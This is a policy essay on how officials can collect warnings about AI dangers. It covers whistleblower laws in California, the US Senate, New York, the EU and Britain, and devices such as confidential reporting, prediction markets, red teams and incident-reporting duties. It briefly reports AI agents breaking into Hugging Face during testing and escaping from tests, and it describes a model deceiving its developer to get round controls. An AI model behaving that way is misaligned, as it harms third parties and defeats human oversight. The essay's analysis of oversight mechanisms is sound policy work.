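In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because much of what they feared was not yet illegal.

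The letter asked AI companies for four commitments. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested shares to punish such criticism. They would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They would let current and former staff discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

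Companies would find the last commitment the hardest to accept, because they would have to tolerate some leaks. American lawmakers have instead focused on reports to the authorities and to managers.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making materially false statements about those risks. LawAI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that breaking these rules is illegal, so any employee who reports a breach to the authorities gets the protection California already gave to reports of illegal acts.

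The law also protects some warnings about danger even when no rule has been broken. According to the text on FindLaw, certain employees may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

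The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify.

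Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents may make these reports. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, would probably not have qualified, and the law would not have covered his public posts in any case. Contractors and outside evaluators don't qualify either, although AI companies often use both for safety testing.

Early drafts of the bill protected every employee, contractor, board member and corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, restricted this protection. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said companies had feared for their trade secrets and reputations. He thought that protecting too many people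 would lead to more abuse.

SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophe before it happens, although the newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws lists warnings given before any harm occurs as unprotected. The comparison is fairer on smaller dangers, because aviation, car and rail workers can report any safety hazard, while SB 53's protection is narrower.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask for a court order while the case continues. The state can also fine the employer up to $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Tech Policy Press's *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long and expensive litigation, partly because the law is unclear about what compensation courts can award.

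A report may also lead to no action, even if the law protects the employee who made it. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, which gives employees less reason to report it.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would cover the whole American AI industry. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

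Insiders could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or their own managers. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights.

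Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but see gaps in it. They object to its wording on a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger, because an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. They also want the bill to cover outside evaluators, breaches of state AI laws and threats to a worker's visa, and to mention shares explicitly. Double pay would not necessarily have compensated Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares.

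Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health, education, labor and pensions committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the Judiciary Committee's chairman to back the bill. In June 2026 two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes.

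Neither version had become law by early December 2026. Unless one does before this Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that a technology industry group hopes the new Democratic majority will pay more attention to consumer protection. That wouldn't necessarily help a bill about employees.

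Other federal bills could strengthen or weaken the existing protection. The draft Great American AI Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act has no such protections, yet it would override SB 53, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. Under that bill, employees could send confidential incident reports to the government, but it would not stop a company from dismissing them for doing so.

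### New York, Europe and Britain

New York has no special provisions for AI whistleblowers because its general labour law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law has covered former employees and contractors since 2022. Whistleblowers must usually try to notify their employer before going to the authorities, unless, for example, they reasonably expect physical harm.

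The European Union extends protection to more people who warn of danger mostly by making more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring such a risk can be a breach. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, including breaches that are very likely but have not yet happened.

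The directive also covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and, as LawAI notes, whistleblowers' relatives. It protects some public disclosures, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. This makes it the closest match to the last commitment in the 2024 letter. However, national courts enforce it, and most staff at the leading AI companies work in the United States.

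| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety staff for catastrophic risks; all employees for breaches of law | Catastrophic risks; breaches of law | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees; fine of up to $10,000 |
| S. 1792 (not passed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, mishandled dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Job back, double lost pay, legal costs |
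| New York labour law | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | Managers, then public bodies | Job back, lost pay, possible punitive damages |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, applicants, relatives | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Company, authorities, sometimes the public | Set by each country; employer must justify the penalty |

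Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody is breaking the law. It also cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. The lifelong clause in DeepMind contracts therefore can't lawfully stop such a report, but it may still deter an employee who doesn't know this.

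### What protection did in the laboratory

Laws like these could bring in more true warnings, more false ones, or both. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested this with 600 participants at the University of Hamburg. In each round, an employer chose whether to break a rule for profit, an employee chose whether to report it, and a prosecutor chose whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then dismiss the employee. Half of the employees were less productive than a replacement would be, so their employers had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they reported.

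Employees who filed a report were safe from dismissal in some sessions and had no protection in others. Protection led to more true reports, but false reports rose even faster.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported falsely | 23% | 81% |
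| More productive employees who reported falsely | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |

Prosecutors investigated fewer reports because they could trust the reports less. The overall chance that misconduct led to an investigation, with or without a report, fell from about 75% to 64% when the employee was less productive, and from about 66% to 60% when the employee was more productive. Employers did not break the rule any less often.

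The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Less productive employees in it were almost certain to lose their jobs unless they filed a report, which guaranteed they would keep them. SB 53 gives no such guarantee, since a company can still dismiss a whistleblower for reasons unrelated to the report. Few safety researchers are likely to be so close to losing their jobs either. But reports could still overwhelm a small state office without AI specialists.

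In another version, employees were protected only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. They made far fewer false reports than when everyone who reported was protected, and employers broke the rule less often. This condition suits fraud but would work poorly for early warnings, since most well-founded warnings of rare disasters turn out to be false alarms.

In the earlier example, a penalty of 5 raised the conscientious person's threshold for speaking to 29%. If the law removed the penalty only for people who proved right, the threshold would still be 23%. Removing it for everyone with a reasonable belief would lower the threshold to 5%.

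### Publicity and rewards

Insiders can't use legal protection they don't know about. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. OSHA issued press releases about violations only when the penalty exceeded a certain amount, so they could compare places where a violation led to a press release with places in the same state where a violation with a smaller penalty did not.

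After a press release, employees at nearby workplaces in the same industry sent OSHA about 15% more tips, or roughly 460 extra tips across 554 press releases. Inspections rose by about 14% and detected violations by 21%, so many of the extra tips were probably sound. The increase in tips came mainly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and it disappeared after about six months.

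The paper is an early draft, and its estimate that the press releases prevented 191 injuries needs checking. The calculation in its footnote gives about two, unless the 0.48% reduction in injuries it uses should be 48%. The results on tips and inspections don't depend on that estimate.

The effect was concentrated in states where more workers belong to unions, which suggests that publicity works best where employees have someone to defend them. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered staff about their rights, but an annual notice may be less persuasive than news that a regulator acted on someone's tip.

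Rewards could offset a social penalty that the law can't prevent. The SEC, which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Annual tips rose from about 3,000 in 2012 to nearly 25,000 in 2024, though two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips.

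The SEC had received roughly 100,000 tips by then, so fewer than one in 200 had led to an award. Many true tips earn no award because they concern small violations or add nothing to a case. Better evidence of the programme's value comes from the accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, who estimated in 2022 that it had reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at the companies most affected.

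Rewards paid out of fines would not easily transfer to AI warnings, because they give nothing to someone who prevents a disaster before anyone breaks the law. Even for breaches, SB 53 caps most penalties at $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked. S. 1792 offers no rewards. An employee of a listed AI company could seek a reward from the SEC for a safety warning, but only if the company had made a false or misleading statement to investors about safety.

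### Secrets, mistakes and proof

Companies worry that employees with whistleblower protection will reveal trade secrets, and some details of AI models could help attackers. Lawmakers have mostly responded by protecting reports to officials rather than to the press. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. A warning about a danger that breaks no law could fall outside that exception, so an employee might be protected from dismissal but still be sued for revealing trade secrets.

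The same restriction leaves out independent evaluators such as METR, with which Tomek Korbak was in contact before OpenAI dismissed him. METR is not a government authority or part of OpenAI, so SB 53 and S. 1792 do not specifically protect disclosures to it. Lawmakers could extend protection to disclosures made to approved evaluators, which would be less risky than protecting every public disclosure.

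All of these laws protect people who make a mistaken report that they reasonably believed. Removing that protection would deter honest people who can't be certain, and anyone who invents a danger already fails the test of reasonable belief. The experiment shows why officials also need staff who can check reports quickly, because false reports do more damage when they make investigators ignore true ones.

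Retaliation is often hard to prove, since a company can cite poor performance or a breach of policy. Under SB 53 and S. 1792, an employee need only show that the report contributed to the penalty. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the penalty anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a penalty comes within 90 days of a report.

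Even a favourable standard of proof may not help much. Sarbanes-Oxley, the law Congress passed after Enron, has a similar standard. Heese and Leonelli cite a study of 677 retaliation complaints in which only 2% ended in a ruling for the employee, though some of the others may have settled. Gitau and colleagues add that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. A narrow definition of who is covered can therefore defeat a claim before anyone considers the evidence, which is the main worry about SB 53.

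If the law's only effect were to fully compensate 2% of those who suffered a penalty of 5, the average penalty would fall to 4.9, and a conscientious person's threshold for speaking would fall only from 28.6% to 28.1%. Protection works mainly if it deters companies from retaliating. A $10,000 fine won't deter them, but a lawsuit that makes internal documents public might.

### What the law can't reach

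A court can order a company to rehire an employee, but it can't make colleagues trust that person or include them in conversations. It also can't easily make another company hire them. S. 1792 would forbid blacklisting, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it probably wouldn't cover a company that rejects an applicant for having spoken out.

Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's work on the ethics of AI until Google dismissed her in 2021. She said in 2023 that she had been terrified that her name "had been scarlet lettered" and that she would never work in technology again, according to the San Francisco Public Press. She did find other work, and so have many of the people who signed the 2024 letter. But colleagues deciding whether to speak have to judge the risk without knowing whether they would too.

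Anonymity could avoid these penalties, but many employees don't trust it. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey in which 59% of respondents thought their identity would be revealed even if they reported a problem anonymously. In a small safety team, few people may know about a failed test, so managers may be able to guess who reported it.

Suppose an insider who warns faces a penalty of 5, of which 3 comes from the employer and 2 from colleagues and future employers. A law that completely removed the employer's share would lower the probability of disaster at which the insider speaks up from 29% to 14%. Someone who thought a disaster 10% likely would still keep quiet, although the public would want to hear from anyone who put the chance above 5%.

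## Ways to collect warnings without relying on individual courage

Whistleblower laws do little about penalties from colleagues and future employers. Other methods try to avoid these penalties by hiding who gave a warning, paying people for being right, appointing someone to disagree, or requiring the company to do the reporting. Depending on the method, officials may receive facts about an event or only a measure of how worried people are.

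### Confidential reports and limited immunity

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System.

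Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send safety reports to NASA. Its analysts read each one, phone the reporter if something is unclear, and return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name. They publish an anonymous version and alert the FAA or the airlines to urgent hazards. If someone who broke a rule reports it within ten days, the FAA waives the fine or suspension, provided the breach was not deliberate and the reporter has had a clean record for the past five years. Immunity and confidentiality do not cover accidents or crimes.

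NASA receives about 100,000 aviation safety reports a year and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The volume suggests that the scheme gets people to speak, but it doesn't show how many accidents the scheme has prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons. Pilots who think the FAA noticed their mistake also have more reason to report it than those who think it went unnoticed. NASA therefore warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. But one good report can reveal a confusing chart or a faulty switch, which the FAA can then check.

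The system suits aviation because hazards usually cause many near misses before they cause a crash. If a fault leads to 30 near misses before an accident, and each has a 10% chance of being reported, NASA has a 96% chance of hearing about the fault in time. With only one near miss, the chance is 10%, and with none it is zero.

AI agents escaping from tests are starting to look more like the first case, and a confidential reporting scheme might work well for them. It would work badly for the extinction that many researchers fear, which may happen without smaller incidents first. AI engineers also usually fear their employer, not a regulator, so a regulator's promise of immunity would remove only the smaller part of the penalty. To address this, some American airlines have signed agreements with their unions and the FAA that limit how the airline itself can punish an employee who reports a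 mistake.

### Asking experts in private

In the 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to stop senior or talkative experts from dominating a group. The experts never meet, and each answers a questionnaire. An organiser sends round the anonymous answers and reasons, and everyone may revise their own. In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five rounds the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360.

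The method removes the social penalty for disagreeing with a colleague in public. But the seven could have converged because they heard better arguments or because they felt uneasy being far from the middle. The final range looks the same either way, and nobody could check the answer. An organiser who reports only that range may also leave out the one expert who knew something the others didn't, so the reasons outliers give are often more useful to an official than the median.

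Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether they have changed their minds. When separate surveys of AI researchers give different results, the researchers may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, began putting monthly questions to a fixed panel of more than 300 AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. A panel like this could show whether the Hugging Face breach changed anyone's mind, though its results could still mislead if worried members drop out faster than the rest.

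Randomised response, which the researcher Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people even from the pollster, so it could help employees who don't trust a promise of anonymity. In a common version, each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Then

share who say yes = 1/2 + 1/2 × share who truly agree.

Suppose a company asks 100 safety staff whether its next model is too dangerous to release. Each person flips a coin in private, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 say yes, about 50 of them did so because of the coin. The other 10 came from the 50 or so who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the staff think the model is too dangerous. A manager who finds out that a particular engineer said yes learns little, because only about 20 of the 60 people who said yes think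 the model is too dangerous. The chance that the engineer thinks so rises from 20% to about 33%.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 39%, and the company would need six times as many people to match the precision of a direct question. The result would be nearly useless in a safety team of 30, yet people need the protection most in small teams.

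Some people also refuse to say yes to an embarrassing view they don't hold, even when they get heads. The psychologist Leslie John, who co-wrote the experiments on disliked messengers, reported with colleagues in 2018 that randomised response sometimes gave lower estimates than direct questions, and even impossible negative ones. If 5 of the 50 people who got heads in the example had said no, 55 would have said yes, and the company would have concluded that only 10% of its staff were worried.

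### Bets and scored forecasts

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests that traders think it about 20% likely. Someone who alone expects trouble can profit if it comes, without persuading anyone or even giving a name. This reverses the incentive in Scharfstein and Stein's model, where forecasters gained nothing from being right alone. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets that Google, Ford and a third company ran for their staff, and found that the markets' forecasts had an average squared error up to 25% lower than those of the companies' experts.

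Those markets concerned things like weekly car sales, which recur often. Rare events give forecasters hardly any feedback. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance of happening in a year, another gives it 3%, and the second is right. In 97 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in those years the first forecaster gets the better score. It would take more than 1,000 independent questions of this kind to distinguish the second forecaster's advantage clearly from luck.

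Long delays also distort prices. At 4% interest, $1 in 30 years is worth about 31 cents today, so a trader who thinks a disaster at that date is 5% likely should pay no more than 1.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. A contract on human extinction is worthless to its owner, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to collect.

A bet on the end of the world can work if the pessimist is paid first, since they couldn't collect afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Leaving aside interest, these terms favour the pessimist only if the chance of the world ending is above 50%. People who think it is 10% would have no financial reason to accept, so an official wouldn't learn of their concern from such a bet.

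The Forecasting Research Institute tried another approach in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute paid some of them for long-range answers that matched what other participants would say, because nobody could check those answers against outcomes. This rewards guessing the consensus, a habit that methods for collecting warnings are meant to break. After months of debate, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. These results show officials that careful people disagree by a factor of about eight, but not which group is more accurate.

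Markets can also face social penalties. In July 2003 two senators denounced a Pentagon plan for a market in which people could have bet on events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations and terrorist attacks. The Pentagon cancelled the plan within a day.

### People appointed to disagree

A devil's advocate has permission to object, so colleagues have less reason to take offence. But the same permission makes the objection less informative. If the advocate would have attacked the plan whatever its merits, listeners can learn about its dangers only from the advocate's arguments, not from the fact that the advocate objected.

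Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested devil's advocates in two studies in 2001. In one, a devil's advocate led group members to think up more arguments for the view they already held. In the other, someone who really disagreed prompted more and better ideas than an advocate did in any of three versions of the role. They concluded that role-playing can't easily reproduce the effect of a sincere dissenter. But their groups were small and met briefly, and an official with no sincere dissenter needs to know whether an advocate is better than nobody. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

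Israel has relied on appointed dissent for longer than most countries. After Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in October 1973, its military intelligence service set up a small review unit to argue against the service's own assessments. The unit is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". According to Israeli press reports, in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023 the head of the unit questioned the belief that Hamas did not want a war, but the service did not change its view.

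A sincere warning also failed that year. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The unit and the analyst both had the courage and permission to speak, so protecting them better could not have fixed the failure of the people who heard them.

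The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, described an earlier stage of the same problem. It found that Britain had prepared mainly for an influenza pandemic, that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion, and that advisers lacked the freedom to disagree. It partly blamed groupthink, and proposed that governments regularly bring in red teams of outsiders to challenge the evidence, plans and advice. Outsiders have no promotion to lose and may not share the advisers' assumptions. A red team could still end up like the Israeli unit unless officials have to answer its objections in writing.

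### Standing scientific assessments

Scientists who would not issue a warning alone may help write one if a government invites them. After the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises the published evidence and recommends no policies. Contributors can describe the case for worrying about loss of control as part of a respectable job, alongside colleagues doing the same, which removes most of the social penalty for speaking first.

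Writing by consensus tends to remove the strongest warnings, because a sentence is more likely to survive when no author objects to it. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists fear overstating a danger more than understating it, and called the resulting habit "erring on the side of least drama". In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. It left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because nobody could estimate them well, but a minister reading quickly would have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. In 2021 the panel put the likely rise by 2100 at up to about a metre if emissions stayed very high, and said that nearly two metres could not be ruled out.

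A statement that every expert can sign can hide how worried some of them are. Of the 100 imaginary researchers from the discussion of surveys, 80 put the chance at 5% and 20 put it at 61%. All of them could sign a statement that the chance is at least 5%, but their average estimate is 16%. An official who would act at 10% would act on the average but not on the statement. The bias could also go the other way if organisers mainly choose worried experts, of whom Bengio is one of the best known. An assessment that prints the spread of estimates avoids both problems.

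Assessments are also slow. The second edition appeared five months before the Hugging Face breach and drew only on published evidence, so its method would not have revealed what OpenAI's staff knew about earlier incidents.

### Duties to report

A legal duty to report moves the decision from an employee to the company, so the person who files the report is obeying the law and does not need to be brave. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers of the most capable models must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

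The duty covers few near misses. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control of a model and theft of or tampering with its weights, count only if someone is injured or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold as in the rules for whistleblowers' reports. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

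OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, but California said that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's attorney general had to subpoena the company for more details of its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

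Companies also don't have to tell the Office about a substantial danger that hasn't yet caused an incident, as LawAI points out, although a safety employee who reports the same danger has legal protection. The closest the law comes to a duty to warn is requiring large developers to send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This could be the most useful part of the law, since the agents in the Hugging Face case were still in testing, but it relies on the company's own assessment.

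Secrecy rules then limit what officials learn. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first weigh trade secrets and security. Legislators are guaranteed only an anonymous, aggregated annual summary, first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If only a handful of incidents qualify, legislators may learn very little from the summary.

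In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026) defend California's law as a way of generating evidence. Governments may lock in bad policies by acting early or respond too late by waiting, so California lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the results. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. But they also say California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

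European rules are less strict. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, gives them two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
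| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the reporting period. Companies must update an unresolved report every four weeks and send a final one, with an analysis of the causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. As worded, the Code would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because it applies to a model's whole life and doesn't require an injury. It also commits companies to making it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025).

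The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies have to report near misses only as patterns connected to a serious incident. This leaves out near misses with no such connection, which are the events aviation learned most from.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators can look for problems that a company hasn't noticed or would prefer not to describe. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord with four voluntary steps, including "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to check the controls, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also quote the accord's suggestion that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Trump called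 the accord "morally binding", but Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, found its enforcement unclear.

The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The commitments quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* don't include sending anything to the government, so an auditor might find a serious danger and tell only the board.

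The European Code counts evaluators as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An auditor whom a laboratory chooses and pays could struggle to meet that standard, especially if it has few other clients. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed corporate frauds were more likely to lose the client, so outside audits partly shift the penalty from the employee to the auditor.

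Outside investigators' access is the other weak point. According to Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI decided the timing and scope. Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wants mandatory reports, preserved logs and guaranteed access alongside government examiners. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, though this too is voluntary.

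Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who also support whistleblowers, points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers two days after signing the accord. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI gives a different reason, but an engineer who must guess how much to tell an evaluator still needs the courage that outside evaluation was meant to make unnecessary.

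Testing before release can't replace reports of what happens afterwards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in complex systems, and adds that models may show unexpected abilities once people start using them.

### Evidence or only opinion

| Device | Cost it removes | What officials receive | Main weakness |
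|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | Punishment and exposure | Evidence about events | Unprecedented harms have few near misses |
| Delphi and expert panels | Disagreeing in public | Opinion, sometimes with reasons | Agreement may not mean accuracy |
| Randomised response | Exposure, even to the pollster | Opinion | Too imprecise for small teams |
| Markets and scored forecasts | Being alone in a view | Opinion, as a probability | Rare and terminal events |
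| Appointed dissenters | Blame for objecting | Arguments | Listeners discount them |
| Standing assessments | Going first | Published evidence | Slow and cautious |
| Mandatory incident reports | Choosing to speak | Evidence about events | High thresholds and secrecy |
| Outside evaluators | Coming forward with proof | Evidence, if the company allows it | Access and independence |

Expert opinion is enough when the experts and the official have the same facts and the official only wants to know how the experts interpret them, but not when only people inside a company know the facts. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and a certain test result is 20 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't. Seeing the result should raise the official's estimate to 51%. A poll of 100 outside experts who haven't seen the result can't provide that evidence,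 however honestly they answer.

Polls and markets also collect information only on the questions that someone thought to ask. A report form with an open text box, like NASA's, lets people describe a danger that nobody at the agency has imagined.
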